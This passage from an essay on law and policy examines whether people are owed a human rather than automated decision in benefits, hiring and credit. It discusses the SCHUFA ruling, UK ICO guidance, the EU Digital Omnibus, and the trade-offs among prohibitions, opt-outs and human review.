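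Institutions that decide by machine should accept this duty whatever else they owe. But it leaves a gap if it replaces human review. Huq holds that an error alone doesn't wrong anyone, and that what matters in Catherine Taylor's case is whether the system that classified her was flawed. He compares this to criminal trials, where some wrongful convictions are accepted under the standard of reasonable doubt. But defendants can also appeal their convictions. Certifying that the benefits office's system meets industry standards, which might be low, would not correct the decisions for the 3,000 people it wrongly refuses.

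Huq argued that machines' technical limits should keep them out of some decisions. He thought machines were unsuited to questions with an ethical component, and so to much of what courts do. But technical limits can change. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, the law professor Cary Coglianese notes that a version of ChatGPT released in March 2023 passed the American bar exam. A lasting case for human judges needs a reason that doesn't depend on what machines cannot yet do.

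Coglianese doubts that any reason is strong enough to support a categorical right to a human decision. Human officials can be opaque, biased and slow, so he asks whether machines do better on the dimensions that matter. If they do, he argues, that counts against entitling people to worse decisions by humans. He thinks people should have a right to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it, and that in time they may demand a right to a decision by a machine. He observes that some customers already prefer automation. People who have used eBay's automated system for settling disputes are more likely to return to the site than those who never had a dispute.

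Coglianese's argument depends on what "better" includes. If it means accurate, quick and consistent, he is probably right about many decisions. If a decision is also better when somebody answers for it, then a right to a better decision will sometimes be a right to a human one, and we must again ask why a human decision might be owed. The eBay example shows that many people would happily do without a human, but not that those who want one are mistaken. Unhappy customers can also leave eBay, whereas a benefit claimant has no other benefits office to go to.

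Adams-Prassl, an Oxford law professor who studies automated management at work, criticises the right on different grounds. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, he (2026) considers the purposes that people have given for Article 22, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". In Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss*, he says that a human in the loop is perhaps a good start but often won't protect anyone from bias or error. He wants the law to secure human agency before, after and above the loop, with more ways to shape and contest automated decision-making.

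Adams-Prassl is criticising the rule as a means of protecting dignity. Dignity can still matter when a rule fails to protect it, and his own proposals aim at a related value. He also doesn't want to remove humans from the process. Ways of contesting a decision afterwards may include human review, provided that the reviewer has more than a nominal role. But his argument does imply that even if a person deserves a human decision, it doesn't follow that the office should put a human next to the machine.

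Some reasons for a human decision still apply when a machine is more accurate, but acting on them means accepting more errors. A claimant who insists on a caseworker at the benefits office raises her risk of a wrongful refusal from 3 in 100 to 4 in 100. She may reasonably think that having someone answer for the decision is worth the added risk, and an opt-out lets her accept that risk for herself. A prohibition on automated decisions makes the same choice for everyone, so it can be justified only by a reason that people share or by the machine being worse than the caseworker.

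| Ground | Does it survive a machine that is more accurate and explains itself better? | Duty it supports | May the person waive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No | Human review where reviewers correct more errors than they make; a prohibition where the machine does worse than people | Yes, where only their own claim is at stake |
| Being heard | Only the wish for a human listener | Opt-out, with human review as second best | Yes |
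| The reasons that produced the decision | No, if the machine's stated legal grounds really drove its decision | Human review that decides afresh; a prohibition on systems that nobody can explain | Yes for their own explanation, but not for the public's interest in lawful decisions |
| Answerability | Yes, unless machines can make commitments | Human review or an opt-out | Yes for what officials owe them, but not for what judges owe the community |
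| Reciprocity and solidarity | Yes | Opt-out; a prohibition for trials | Yes for an opt-out, no for trials |
| Judgment by someone who could stand in one's place | Yes, if self-rule matters for its own sake | A prohibition on automated criminal verdicts | No |
| Recognition and moral weight | Yes | Opt-out; perhaps a prohibition for the gravest decisions | Yes |
| Democratic values | Yes | A prohibition, owed mainly to the public | No |

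## Working out which decisions are covered and who owes the duty

Most of what an institution's computers do gives no one a right to a human decision. To find out whether any of the three duties applies to an outcome, the institution has to answer four questions. Did a system make a decision about someone? Does the decision affect that person's rights, duties or basic interests enough to be covered? Did the system make it without meaningful human involvement? If several organisations took part, which of them made the decision?

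A hiring round shows where each question gets difficult. A company receives 10,000 applications for 100 trainee jobs. Those two figures come from *Key findings*, part of a report on recruitment by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator. The other figures are invented. An online form turns away the 1,000 applicants who say they don't have the right to work in the country. The other 9,000 take an assessment run on a supplier's software, which labels 6,000 of them red, 2,000 amber and 1,000 green. The hiring manager reads all the green applications and 500 of the amber ones. She glances at the rest and rejects them with a click. She then interviews 300 people and hires 100.

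A human chose the 100 people the company hired, and the company would probably say that a human makes all its hiring decisions. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), advises organisations to consider the questions about the decision, its significance and its automation together. An employer that picks out the wrong decision will also look for the human in the wrong place. If the company thinks the decision is the choice of 100 people from 300 interviewees, it will find a manager there and look no further. It would do better to start with someone it rejected and work back to the last point at which the result could realistically have been different. For an applicant with a red label, that point was the assessment.

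### Is there a decision?

The GDPR does not define "decision". In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO takes it to mean a conclusion, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights. On this reading, a machine that only applies a rule somebody has already set makes no decision of its own. If a shop chooses in advance which payment cards to accept and its terminal rejects yours, a person made that decision. The ICO treats yes-or-no screening questions in recruitment ("kill questions") the same way. If such a question screened out 1,000 applicants who said they had no right to work, their rejections would therefore fall outside the rules on automated decisions.

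The exclusion is reasonable as long as the facts are right. Someone at the company can answer for the rule, and applying it takes no judgment about the applicant. But an applicant who misread the question, or whose visa arrived the next morning, needs a person as much as Catherine Taylor did when a background check wrongly flagged her, because whoever set the rule never looked at the applicant's case. An institution that relies on the exclusion should at least give people a way to correct the facts.

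The exclusion could also reach far beyond payment cards. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) describes European systems for housing and unemployment benefits that apply if-then rules, such as paying people whose income is below a threshold. If applying a fixed rule never counted as a decision, such a system could end someone's income without anybody having "decided" anything. The ICO's example of an automated benefit decision involves profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour, so it doesn't settle whether a system without profiling makes decisions. The risk to people's income is a good reason to read the exclusion narrowly.

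This reasoning does not extend to an employer's rule to "reject everyone with a red label". A person set that rule too, but the label comes from an evaluation of the applicant, which the right-to-work question does not involve. The ICO gives the example of a lettings platform that analyses people's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour and then allows or blocks a lease. Allowing or blocking the lease is a decision even if a manager chose the cut-off.

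The company could also argue that the label is only information and that the decision comes later, when the manager clicks. The EU's highest court considered a similar argument in a case about credit.

### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a German company that sells lenders information about how likely people are to repay. It calculates a score by grouping each person with others who have similar characteristics and assuming that the person will behave as they did. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

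In October 2018, OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret Article 22 of the GDPR.

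The Court answered yes in *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, December 2023), finding that three conditions were met. First, there must be a decision, and the Court held that this term is broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation, since under the GDPR's preamble a decision "may include a measure". Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. Third, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. Here the Court relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. It concluded that calculating a score that plays such a "determining role" is itself a decision.

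The Court then considered what would happen if scoring were treated as preparation and only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. OQ could not demand an explanation of the scoring logic from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. She might be entitled to an explanation from the lender, but the lender generally wouldn't have it. The Court called this a gap in legal protection and saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22.

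The judgment also addresses the dispute over whether Article 22 prohibits automated decisions or only lets people object to them. Huq had earlier read the text on its face as creating an opt-out. The Court described Article 22 as "a prohibition in principle" that applies even if nobody invokes it. Scoring like SCHUFA's is therefore unlawful in the EU unless one of the article's exceptions applies and the required safeguards are in place.

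Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, explains that the duty to comply with Article 22 now falls on the credit reference agency "rather than just on the lender". This is clearly an improvement for people seeking information about their score, because the agency knows how it calculated the score and can correct the data. But an employee of SCHUFA can only change OQ's score, not lend her money, so she could win her argument with SCHUFA and still have no loan unless the lender reconsiders her application. The two companies' duties need to be linked so that a corrected score leads to a new lending decision.

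A scorer's legal position now also depends partly on how its customers use its scores. A score is a decision if banks refuse almost everyone below a certain number, but it may be only decision support at a bank whose loan officers regularly lend to people with low scores. SCHUFA can't tell which applies from its own calculations, so it would have to ask its customers how they use the scores or check how often they depart from them.

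Huq cites *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that a risk score may not be "the determinative factor" in judging whether an offender can live under supervision in the community. To address excessive reliance on scores, the Wisconsin court restricted the judge who receives the score, while the CJEU placed duties on the company that produces it. An institution designing its own arrangements can both restrict the people who receive scores and place duties on those who produce them.

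### Does it affect the person enough?

The legal test is whether a decision has a legal effect or a "similarly significant" one. This is close to the test Ober and Tasioulas propose, which concerns rights, duties and basic interests. Refusing a visa, setting someone's tax bill and imposing a fine all have legal effects. Refusing credit or a job may not change the person's legal rights, but the ICO treats it as similarly significant because it affects their circumstances and opportunities. The ICO thinks a film recommendation usually does not have such an effect.

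The match with Ober and Tasioulas is imperfect. A small parking charge has a legal effect but hardly touches anyone's basic interests. The British test for law enforcement is narrower and covers only *adverse* effects, so a mistake in someone's favour gives that person no claim, though it may matter to a victim.

The same decision can also be serious for one person and trivial for another. A frozen bank account may only inconvenience someone with savings elsewhere but cause someone without savings to miss rent. The ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everybody unless they can confidently identify the people a decision will significantly affect. This is sensible for opt-outs and human review, because people who don't mind the decision will rarely use them. Applying a prohibition to everybody would be expensive, because it requires a human decision for every person in the category.

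Institutions most often underestimate significance by looking at one step alone. If a red label means that nobody will read an application, the applicant loses the chance of a job, even though applicants never see the label and attaching it changes nothing by itself. According to Biber, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, in cases about the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, treated the small steps of assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and scoring them for fraud as automated decisions, along with deactivating drivers' accounts. A system that assigns all of a driver's rides controls the driver's income, although a single ride makes little difference to it.

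Steps can also add up across companies. An applicant rejected by one employer can apply elsewhere, but if 50 employers use the same assessment and it marks her down each time for the same trait, it could keep her out of a whole line of work. The supplier might see this pattern, though no single employer would.

### Is it solely automated?

The GDPR doesn't define "solely". Read literally, the word would let an employer avoid the duty by having someone click "reject". Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision in Britain is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must also consider how far the decision was reached through profiling.

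The EU and British tests are closer than their wording suggests. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* notes that the regulator already required more than token human involvement under the old British rule, which used the GDPR's wording. The EU and Britain differ more in how they treat a decision that meets the test, since the EU allows it only under an exception and Britain usually allows it with safeguards.

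Under the ICO's draft guidance, the person involved in a decision should, in every case, have the authority to change the result, understand the system and its limits, and take account of the relevant data. Spot-checking some decisions doesn't count as human involvement in the others. Just clicking to approve a result doesn't meet this standard, though how an institution can verify that its staff meet it in practice is a separate problem.

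The human also has to be involved at the right time. People take part in every automated decision at some stage, since they design the system, choose the weights, enter the data and answer complaints, so Huq treats the right as a matter of when humans are involved. Under the ICO's guidance, involvement has to come early enough to change the result before the organisation applies it to the person. Designing the system is too early, because the designers couldn't have altered a particular applicant's outcome, and reading the application after she complains is too late to change how the company first decided.

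LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), written with the law firm Shoosmiths, points out that a human check can serve two purposes. It can determine whether a decision counts as solely automated, or it can be one of the safeguards the law requires. If nobody at an employer looks at a rejection until the appeal, the rejection was solely automated and the appeals desk is one of the safeguards the employer owes. An employer that confuses the two purposes may wrongly think the desk takes its rejections outside the rules.

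British law uses a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as "entirely" automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. The opportunity is enough, even if nobody uses it. Under this test, the hiring manager's click would keep her rejections from counting as entirely automated, although it isn't enough under the ordinary test.

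Applied to the hiring round, the ordinary test gives these results:

| What happened to the applicant | Number | Did a system make a decision? | Did a human consider the case in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered no to the right-to-work question | 1,000 | No, on the ICO's reading | No |
| Got a red label, and the manager only glanced at the application | 6,000 | Yes | No |
| Got an amber label, and the manager only glanced at the application | 1,500 | Yes | No |
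| Got a green or amber label, and the manager read the application | 1,500 | No, the system supported her decision | Yes |

The company made 7,500 solely automated decisions, all of them rejections. The manager's training may have told her to review every score, as it did in a similar case that the ICO describes, but the decisions were still solely automated. Spending ten minutes on each application would have taken her 1,250 hours, or about 33 weeks of full-time work. The company bought the software to avoid that work, but it can't claim that a human decided unless someone does it. Otherwise, it has to accept that it makes automated decisions and provide the safeguards.

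Employers make this mistake in practice. ICO's *Introduction* reports that the regulator contacted 37 employers about their recruitment tools during 2025. Most thought the rules on automated decisions were unlikely to apply to them, but the ICO concluded that 16 were likely to be making such decisions. That proportion isn't an estimate for employers in general, because the ICO chose employers that seemed likely to use these tools, and ICO's *Recruitment rewired* describes the exercise as voluntary engagement, not an audit. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

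People who score well in these systems tend to get more human attention. An employer that checks the files of people it hired will find that a manager considered each one carefully, so it needs to check the files of people it rejected.

### Hybrid decisions

Some arrangements are harder to classify than the manager's click. *The right to human decision*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes this as a practical problem to solve before anyone implements the right. The line between human and AI decisions is already unclear in some cases, and the author expects hybrid decision-makers, made up of people and AI, to blur it further.

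It is easier to work out which decisions are covered if the institution classifies each decision instead of the whole system. For example, software might reject the clearly weak applicants and pass the doubtful ones to a manager. A rejected applicant couldn't learn from the label "partly human" whether a person had considered her case. If the software rejected her, that decision was solely automated, even if the manager carefully reviewed other applicants.

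Splitting a decision into parts can also help show whether a human made it. If software sets a pay band and a manager chooses a figure within it, the manager has decided only the figure. A worker who objects to the band has had no human decision on that point.

Splitting the decision doesn't help when the machine shapes what the human knows. A hiring manager who reads applications only as AI summaries with draft recommendations cannot consider an applicant's explanation for a two-year employment gap if the summary leaves it out, even if she has the authority and time to disagree. Her involvement is meaningful only if she can consult the original application and does so when it might matter. Even then, her contribution is a matter of degree, but the law requires a yes-or-no answer.

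In doubtful cases, the institution should treat the decision as automated. If it is wrong, some people get a human review they weren't owed. If it makes the opposite mistake, people lose the safeguards and may never learn that their rejection was automated.

### What is now in force in Britain

The new British rules took full effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they are not retroactive, so the old Article 22 still governs a rejection from January 2026. Besides the restriction on special categories of data, the new rules ban solely automated significant decisions that rely on a "recognised legitimate interest". This is a purpose the law has approved in advance, so the organisation doesn't have to weigh the effect on the people concerned. The ban prevents it from making a significant decision about someone by machine when nobody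 has considered the effect on them.

The campaigning charity Public Law Project objected to the change in its *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*, describing it as removing people's existing right for every decision that doesn't use special category data. The Act also lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement and which effects count as significant. A minister could use this power to rule out rubber-stamping or to accept it as meaningful involvement. Regulations can change what the law requires of the hiring company, but not whether anyone considered the applicant.

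The regulator's interpretation isn't final either. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is a consultation draft, updated on 31 March 2026, that will inform a statutory code of practice. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In mid-November the Commission still described its guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming". The exclusion for fixed rules comes from the draft, so it could change after an employer has relied on it.

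### Who made the decision, and who owes what

Data protection law places most duties on the "controller", the organisation that determines why and how to use the personal data. In Britain, the controller must provide the safeguards for decisions taken "by or on behalf of" it, so hiring a supplier does not pass the duty on. The trainee scheme is the company's, and the company uses the labels to reject people, so it made the 7,500 automated decisions even though it didn't write the software.

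The supplier would be more like SCHUFA if it built profiles from its own data, chose the weights itself and sold the results to employers that nearly always followed them. It would then be making decisions too, at least on the CJEU's reasoning. The CJEU's judgment came after Britain left the EU and doesn't bind British courts, but its argument about gaps is useful anywhere. Whenever several organisations share a decision, someone should check that the affected person could get everything she is owed from one of them. The duties are badly divided if each organisation could truthfully say that the job was another's.

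AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, will make it harder to identify the controller. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that the regulator has asked for evidence on who counts as the controller when an organisation uses an agent. The ICO has already answered part of this question in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, which says that an organisation can't transfer its responsibility by having an agent do the work. An agent cannot owe an applicant anything, so the duty must rest with an organisation or a person.

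A sensible division gives each duty to whoever can fulfil it. The company owes applicants the human decision or review, because only the company can hire them. It must give the manager enough time, access to the applications and the authority to depart from the scores.

The supplier cannot hire anyone, but it knows what its software measures and where it fails, and it should tell the company. It should not sell a tool as decision support if customers can only use it at the promised speed by letting it decide. The ICO expects developers to review how they design and market recruitment tools for this reason. The company also has to ask, because the ICO wants organisations to obtain evidence from their suppliers and not rely only on labels or contractual promises.

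The Swedish town of Trelleborg automated some of its welfare decisions, and Biber reports that neither its officials nor the software company satisfactorily explained how the system reached them. When the journalist Freddi Ramel asked for the code, the town argued that it was a trade secret, but a court ruled that it was a public document. Claimants shouldn't have to go to court to find out how their town makes decisions, and a public body shouldn't buy a system on terms that leave it unable to explain those decisions.

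The hiring manager has a duty too. Once the company assigns her an application, she should actually consider it rather than pretend to. But she is only obliged to do what she can. If the company gives her two weeks to deal with 9,000 applications, most of the blame for the unread ones belongs to the people who set the deadline. She should tell them that she can't do it, and they shouldn't put her name on the rejections to make it look as if a person made the decisions.

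The state owes the duties directly when it makes decisions about people itself, as the benefits office does, and it also has to protect people from private decision-makers. Job applicants can do little to protect themselves, because they usually can't see how a company rejected them. Most of the privacy information that the ICO reviewed was too vague to tell candidates properly how employers were using their data. The state therefore needs to require disclosure, fund a regulator that can inspect companies, and give people a court to go to if the regulator gets it wrong. OQ needed a court because the regulator had rejected her complaint.

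The CJEU held that a member state that authorises automated decisions under Article 22 must also provide safeguards, including measures to reduce errors and a right to human intervention. The state also may not fix in advance the outcome of balancing a company's interests against an individual's. The German court had doubts about German law on this point, because that law regulated the use of credit scores but not their calculation.

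The company's moral duty remains even if the state protects people badly. An employer in a country with no rule on automated decisions would still wrong an applicant by rejecting her without the human consideration it owed her, though she could complain only to the employer.

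## How strong each duty is, and how to choose among them

One duty can be "stronger" than another in at least six different senses, and a duty that is strong in one sense may be weak in another. A prohibition on automated decisions is therefore not necessarily stronger than an opt-out, nor an opt-out stronger than human review. A campaigner who demands a prohibition and settles for review has not necessarily accepted a weaker duty.

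### What "stronger" can mean

A duty may be stronger because it applies without anyone having to ask, or because it puts a human in charge before the decision takes effect. In the hypothetical benefits office, a prohibition on automated decisions does both. An opt-out puts a human in charge before the decision takes effect, but only for people who ask. Human review usually happens only on request and after the decision has taken effect.

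The ranking starts to fail when we consider whether a duty can be waived. A duty that the claimant can't waive binds the office more tightly but gives her less control. Prohibitions can also be waivable. Article 22 of the GDPR, for example, generally forbids significant automated decisions but allows them with explicit consent. A legislature could instead let people contest such decisions and void any agreement not to contest them. That review duty would be stronger than Article 22 in this respect, because nobody could waive it.

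A claimant who doesn't opt out of an automated decision has not waived her right to a human one. She may be content with a machine or may not know that she had a choice, and the institution can't tell which. An institution has a much better case for relying on a waiver made after the decision than on one made before it. Someone who signs away review on the application form doesn't know what the system will decide, but once the refusal arrives, she knows what she would be accepting.

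Exceptions can undo a prohibition almost entirely. Suppose the law forbids the office to let the system decide unless the claimant consents, and 95,000 of 100,000 claimants tick the consent box on the form. Only 5,000 get a human decision, the same number as if claimants had a right to opt out and 5% used it. A review duty with no exceptions could easily protect more people.

Other interests also override some duties more easily than others. Suppose a bank's system detects at three in the morning that someone is emptying a customer's account. A duty to have a human decide before the account is frozen would have to yield, because the money would be gone before anyone woke up. The emergency would not override a duty to have someone review the freeze the next morning, because it would be over by then. Other interests outweigh a duty more often when it demands more, so the duty of review is probably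 the hardest of the three to override.

Finally, the duties differ in how much an institution must give up to meet them, and this affects everything else. A legislature that finds a prohibition too expensive will add exceptions, and a manager who can't afford to comply may give each caseworker only three minutes per file.

| | Prohibition | Opt-out | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it bind without a request? | Yes | No | No |
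| When does a human decide? | Before the decision takes effect | Before the decision takes effect, for those who ask | Usually after it takes effect, for those who contest it |
| Can the person waive it? | Only if the rule allows it and nobody else has a stake | Usually | Usually, and with most knowledge once the decision is out |
| How many exceptions does it tend to need? | Many, unless it covers few decisions | Some, mainly for urgent cases | Few |
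| How readily do other interests override it? | Most readily | Less readily | Least readily |
| What does it cost? | Human time for every case | Human time for each opt-out | Human time for each challenge |

The duties rank differently from row to row, so anyone designing these arrangements would do better to ask what people need protection from. If most people will never make a request, they need a duty that applies without one. Where emergencies are common, the duty needs to be one that stays in force during them.

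### Does review satisfy the right?

Tasioulas has described the right in two ways that don't obviously fit together. When the interviewer in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* presented it as a right to have a human review a machine's decision, Tasioulas replied that "it's not a right to appeal from an AI-based decision" but "primarily a right to have a decision made by a human". He connected it with the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's thesis that computers should never be allowed to make certain decisions. Yet the later paper by Ober and Tasioulas counts appeals among the forms of the right.

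The word "primarily" may reconcile the two accounts, if an appeal is a secondary form of the right. But then an office that offers only an appeal gives its claimants only the secondary form, while the later paper treats the office as fully respecting the right whenever AI may make the decision. Governments have mostly endorsed the version that Tasioulas set aside in the interview. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed such a right, which it describes as review by humans with the final say.

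Whether they have endorsed the right itself depends on whether human review satisfies the claim to a human decision or only makes up for setting it aside. Suppose a man takes his neighbour's car without asking, to drive an injured child to hospital, and fills the tank the next day. He did the right thing, but he owes her the petrol because he set aside her claim to decide who drives her car. The petrol doesn't satisfy that claim. Human review might likewise make up for setting aside a person's claim to a human decision without satisfying it.

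Suppose an automated system recommends stopping a claimant's payments, but the payments continue until a caseworker has considered the case afresh. A human then makes the decision before anything happens to her, so it is hard to see what complaint she would still have. This kind of review amounts to an opt-out that she uses after seeing the system's recommendation.

Suppose an automated system stops a woman's benefit payments in March, and in June a caseworker restores them and pays her what she missed. A person is now responsible for the decision, but for three months she lived under one that no person had made. The back payment makes up for the lost money but not for the lack of a human decision during those months. This problem would be worse in a criminal case, because a reviewer can release someone imprisoned by an automated decision but can't give back the weeks already served.

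Review can satisfy the right if the reviewer decides afresh and the machine's decision has had no lasting effect in the meantime. Otherwise, review is at least partly compensation for failing to meet the right. Whether review is enough also depends on why people have the right. A claimant who only wants a correct answer gets nearly all of what she wants from a quick correction. But if a defendant objects because people who govern themselves should judge one another, a machine's verdict wrongs him as soon as it takes effect, even if a judge quickly replaces it.

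If an office wants review to do more than compensate claimants afterward, it should delay the effect of a refusal until the claimant has had time to contest it. This is simple when the claimant already receives the benefit. For a new claim, the office would have to pay provisionally, and it might struggle to recover the money from people who don't qualify.

None of this helps people who don't contest their refusals. Some of them understood the offer and turned it down, which is something like a choice. Others never knew about it, so they received neither a human decision nor any compensation for the lack of one.

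### Article 22 as a prohibition or a right to object

The dispute over Article 22 is about what an institution owes to people who don't object to automated decisions. The phrase "right not to be subject to" such a decision suggests a right that someone has to invoke, and nearby rights in the same law, such as the right to have data erased, work that way. On this reading, Article 22 creates an opt-out, and an institution may automate decisions until someone objects.

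The exception for explicit consent is good evidence against this reading. If an institution could automate until someone objected, it wouldn't need anyone's consent. The EU's highest court also rejected this reading in the SCHUFA case on credit scores.

The two readings require very different amounts of work. Suppose that only 5% of the benefits office's claimants express any preference. If they have to object to automation, caseworkers decide 5,000 claims. If the office needs explicit consent and 5% give it, caseworkers decide 95,000. Claimants have the same two options in both cases, but the consent rule takes the office 19 times as many hours because caseworkers must decide the claims of everyone who says nothing.

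Article 22 allows automated decisions under its contract and consent exceptions but requires human intervention for them. The broader those exceptions are, the more often a person gets a review of an automated decision instead of a prohibition on it.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing those exceptions in the Digital Omnibus, a bill meant to simplify several EU digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording. The proposal would have kept the existing exceptions, letting an institution make a significant decision by machine "only where" the decision was necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. But it would have removed the phrase "right not to be subject" and applied the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.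 It would have replaced only the article's first two paragraphs, so the duty to provide human intervention would have remained.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, opposed the change. In *Beyond Simplification*, it argued that the Commission was turning a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The two are logically equivalent, since a machine that may decide only in three kinds of case may not decide in any other. But the Commission's version would no longer have named anyone as the holder of a right. That would have been a loss, because institutions can be bound by a rule without owing a duty to the person affected.

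EDRi had a better objection to the contract exception. It reads the present law strictly, so that automation is necessary only if the contract can't be carried out without it, not just because it is cheaper or faster. A bank with loan officers could hardly ever pass that test, but it could often meet the Commission's proposed wording. EDRi called the new test circular, since a company could build its service around automated decisions and then cite that design as proof that it needed them. This slightly overstates the problem, because the decision itself would still have to be necessary for the contract, as a credit check may be for a loan. But the exception would no longer limit automation much.

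The member states' governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, first rejected the amendment. The presidency, the member state chairing the talks, deleted it in February 2026. EDRi welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) and advised against reopening the issue.

By April the presidency had reopened the article at the request of several governments. According to an explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the new compromise left the prohibition, the "right not to be subject" and the three exceptions unchanged. It moved the looser test of necessity to a recital, one of the numbered paragraphs in a law's preamble. Under that recital, an institution that relies on a contract would not have to show that only a machine could make the decision. The draft negotiating mandate of June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for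 a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept this clarification.

A recital creates no duty by itself, but courts use recitals to interpret the articles, as the judges in the SCHUFA case did when they decided that a credit score could be a "decision". Moving the looser test to the recitals may therefore have changed less than it appears to. Critics who wanted more deregulation also objected. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that the Council's version of the Omnibus as a whole "trims the statute, fattens the recitals" and gives more interpretive power to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary.

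If the June text became law, many borrowers who are now protected by a prohibition would instead have a right of review, although the list of exceptions would look the same. The change would not help the benefits office the way it would help lenders, because a claim for a state benefit is not normally a contract. The office would still need consent or a law authorising its system.

EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers what they agreed on personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22. Negotiations between the EU institutions can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position. The privacy group noyb, in its *Ranking*, analysed more than 1,000 amendments by members of the Parliament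 to the parts on data protection and online privacy. In early December, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in its *Digital Omnibus* that the Parliament's talks had paused because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, was divided. EU leaders had wanted the pending simplification packages agreed by the end of 2026, which now looks very unlikely for this one. Until it passes, Article 22 remains a prohibition with its present exceptions.

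### How to choose

An institution should first identify which ground for the right to a human decision is at stake, because that can settle the choice among duties. For example, if the ground is the public's interest in having human judges, a defendant cannot waive the right to one.

When the reason for the right doesn't settle which duty applies, whether a decision can be reversed often matters more than how grave it is. Losing a month's income is grave, but a reviewer who acts within days can put most of the harm right. If nobody can undo a grave decision, a human needs to be involved before it takes effect.

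Whether a decision can be reversed also depends on whether the institution has anything left to give. A benefits office can pay a wrongly refused claimant without taking money from another claimant. A company that has filled its 100 trainee jobs can't hire an applicant whom its software wrongly rejected unless it creates another job or dismisses someone. For competitions with a fixed number of places, such as university admission, an opt-out or a review that finishes before the institution fills the places is therefore better than a later review.

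Time pressure is a reason to let the machine act first and have a human review the case soon afterwards, as with the frozen bank account. It is a much weaker reason when the institution created the pressure. A benefits office that dismissed half its caseworkers can't use its backlog to justify making claimants accept automated decisions.

The number of decisions an institution makes matters mainly for a prohibition on automated decisions, which requires human work on every case. An opt-out or a review adds work only when someone uses it. A parking authority that issues two million small fines a year has a strong argument against deciding each by hand but a weak one against reviewing the few thousand that drivers contest. High volume is no excuse when each decision is grave, however, so a court system with many defendants needs many judges.

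People find it harder to make any request of an institution they depend on. Workers may hesitate to opt out of their employer's rating system for fear of looking difficult, and contesting a rating afterwards could be even more awkward. The more people depend on an institution, the less it should conclude from their silence, and the stronger the case for a duty that applies even if no one asks.

The same problem affects consent. Suppose the office offers a machine's decision in two days or a caseworker's in eleven weeks. A claimant with no food in the house will choose the machine, and she is probably wise to, but the office can't treat her choice as a freely given waiver if it could have shortened the queue. Human decisions take longer, and people can freely accept a delay that nobody could reasonably avoid. But an institution undermines consent when it attaches extra delay, expense or suspicion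 to refusing. A person also needs to know what kind of decision she is consenting to and what she gives up. If an institution can't meet these conditions, it should not rely on consent to escape a prohibition.

These considerations can conflict. Allocating a hospital's last intensive-care bed, for example, is a grave, irreversible and urgent decision. The hospital should prepare by keeping a doctor on call, since later review would not help a patient who has died. The duty to have a human decide might still yield when no doctor can answer in time, but this should rarely happen in a well-run hospital.

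### The benefits office under each duty

In the earlier figures for the benefits office, the system wrongly refuses 3,000 of 100,000 claimants and rightly refuses 27,000. If caseworkers decided every claim, they would wrongly refuse 4,000 and spend an hour on each claim. Suppose also, using invented rates, that 5% of claimants would opt out, that 10% of wrongly refused and 5% of rightly refused people would seek review, and that reviewers would spend an hour on each case and correct 70% of the wrongful refusals they see.

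Under a prohibition, the office needs 100,000 hours and wrongly refuses 4,000 people. Under an opt-out, caseworkers decide 5,000 claims and wrongly refuse 4% of them, or 200 people. The system decides the other 95,000 and wrongly refuses 3%, or 2,850 people, for a total of 3,050. Under human review, 300 wrongly refused and 1,350 rightly refused people ask for review. The reviewers spend 1,650 hours and correct 210 refusals, leaving 2,790 wrongful refusals.

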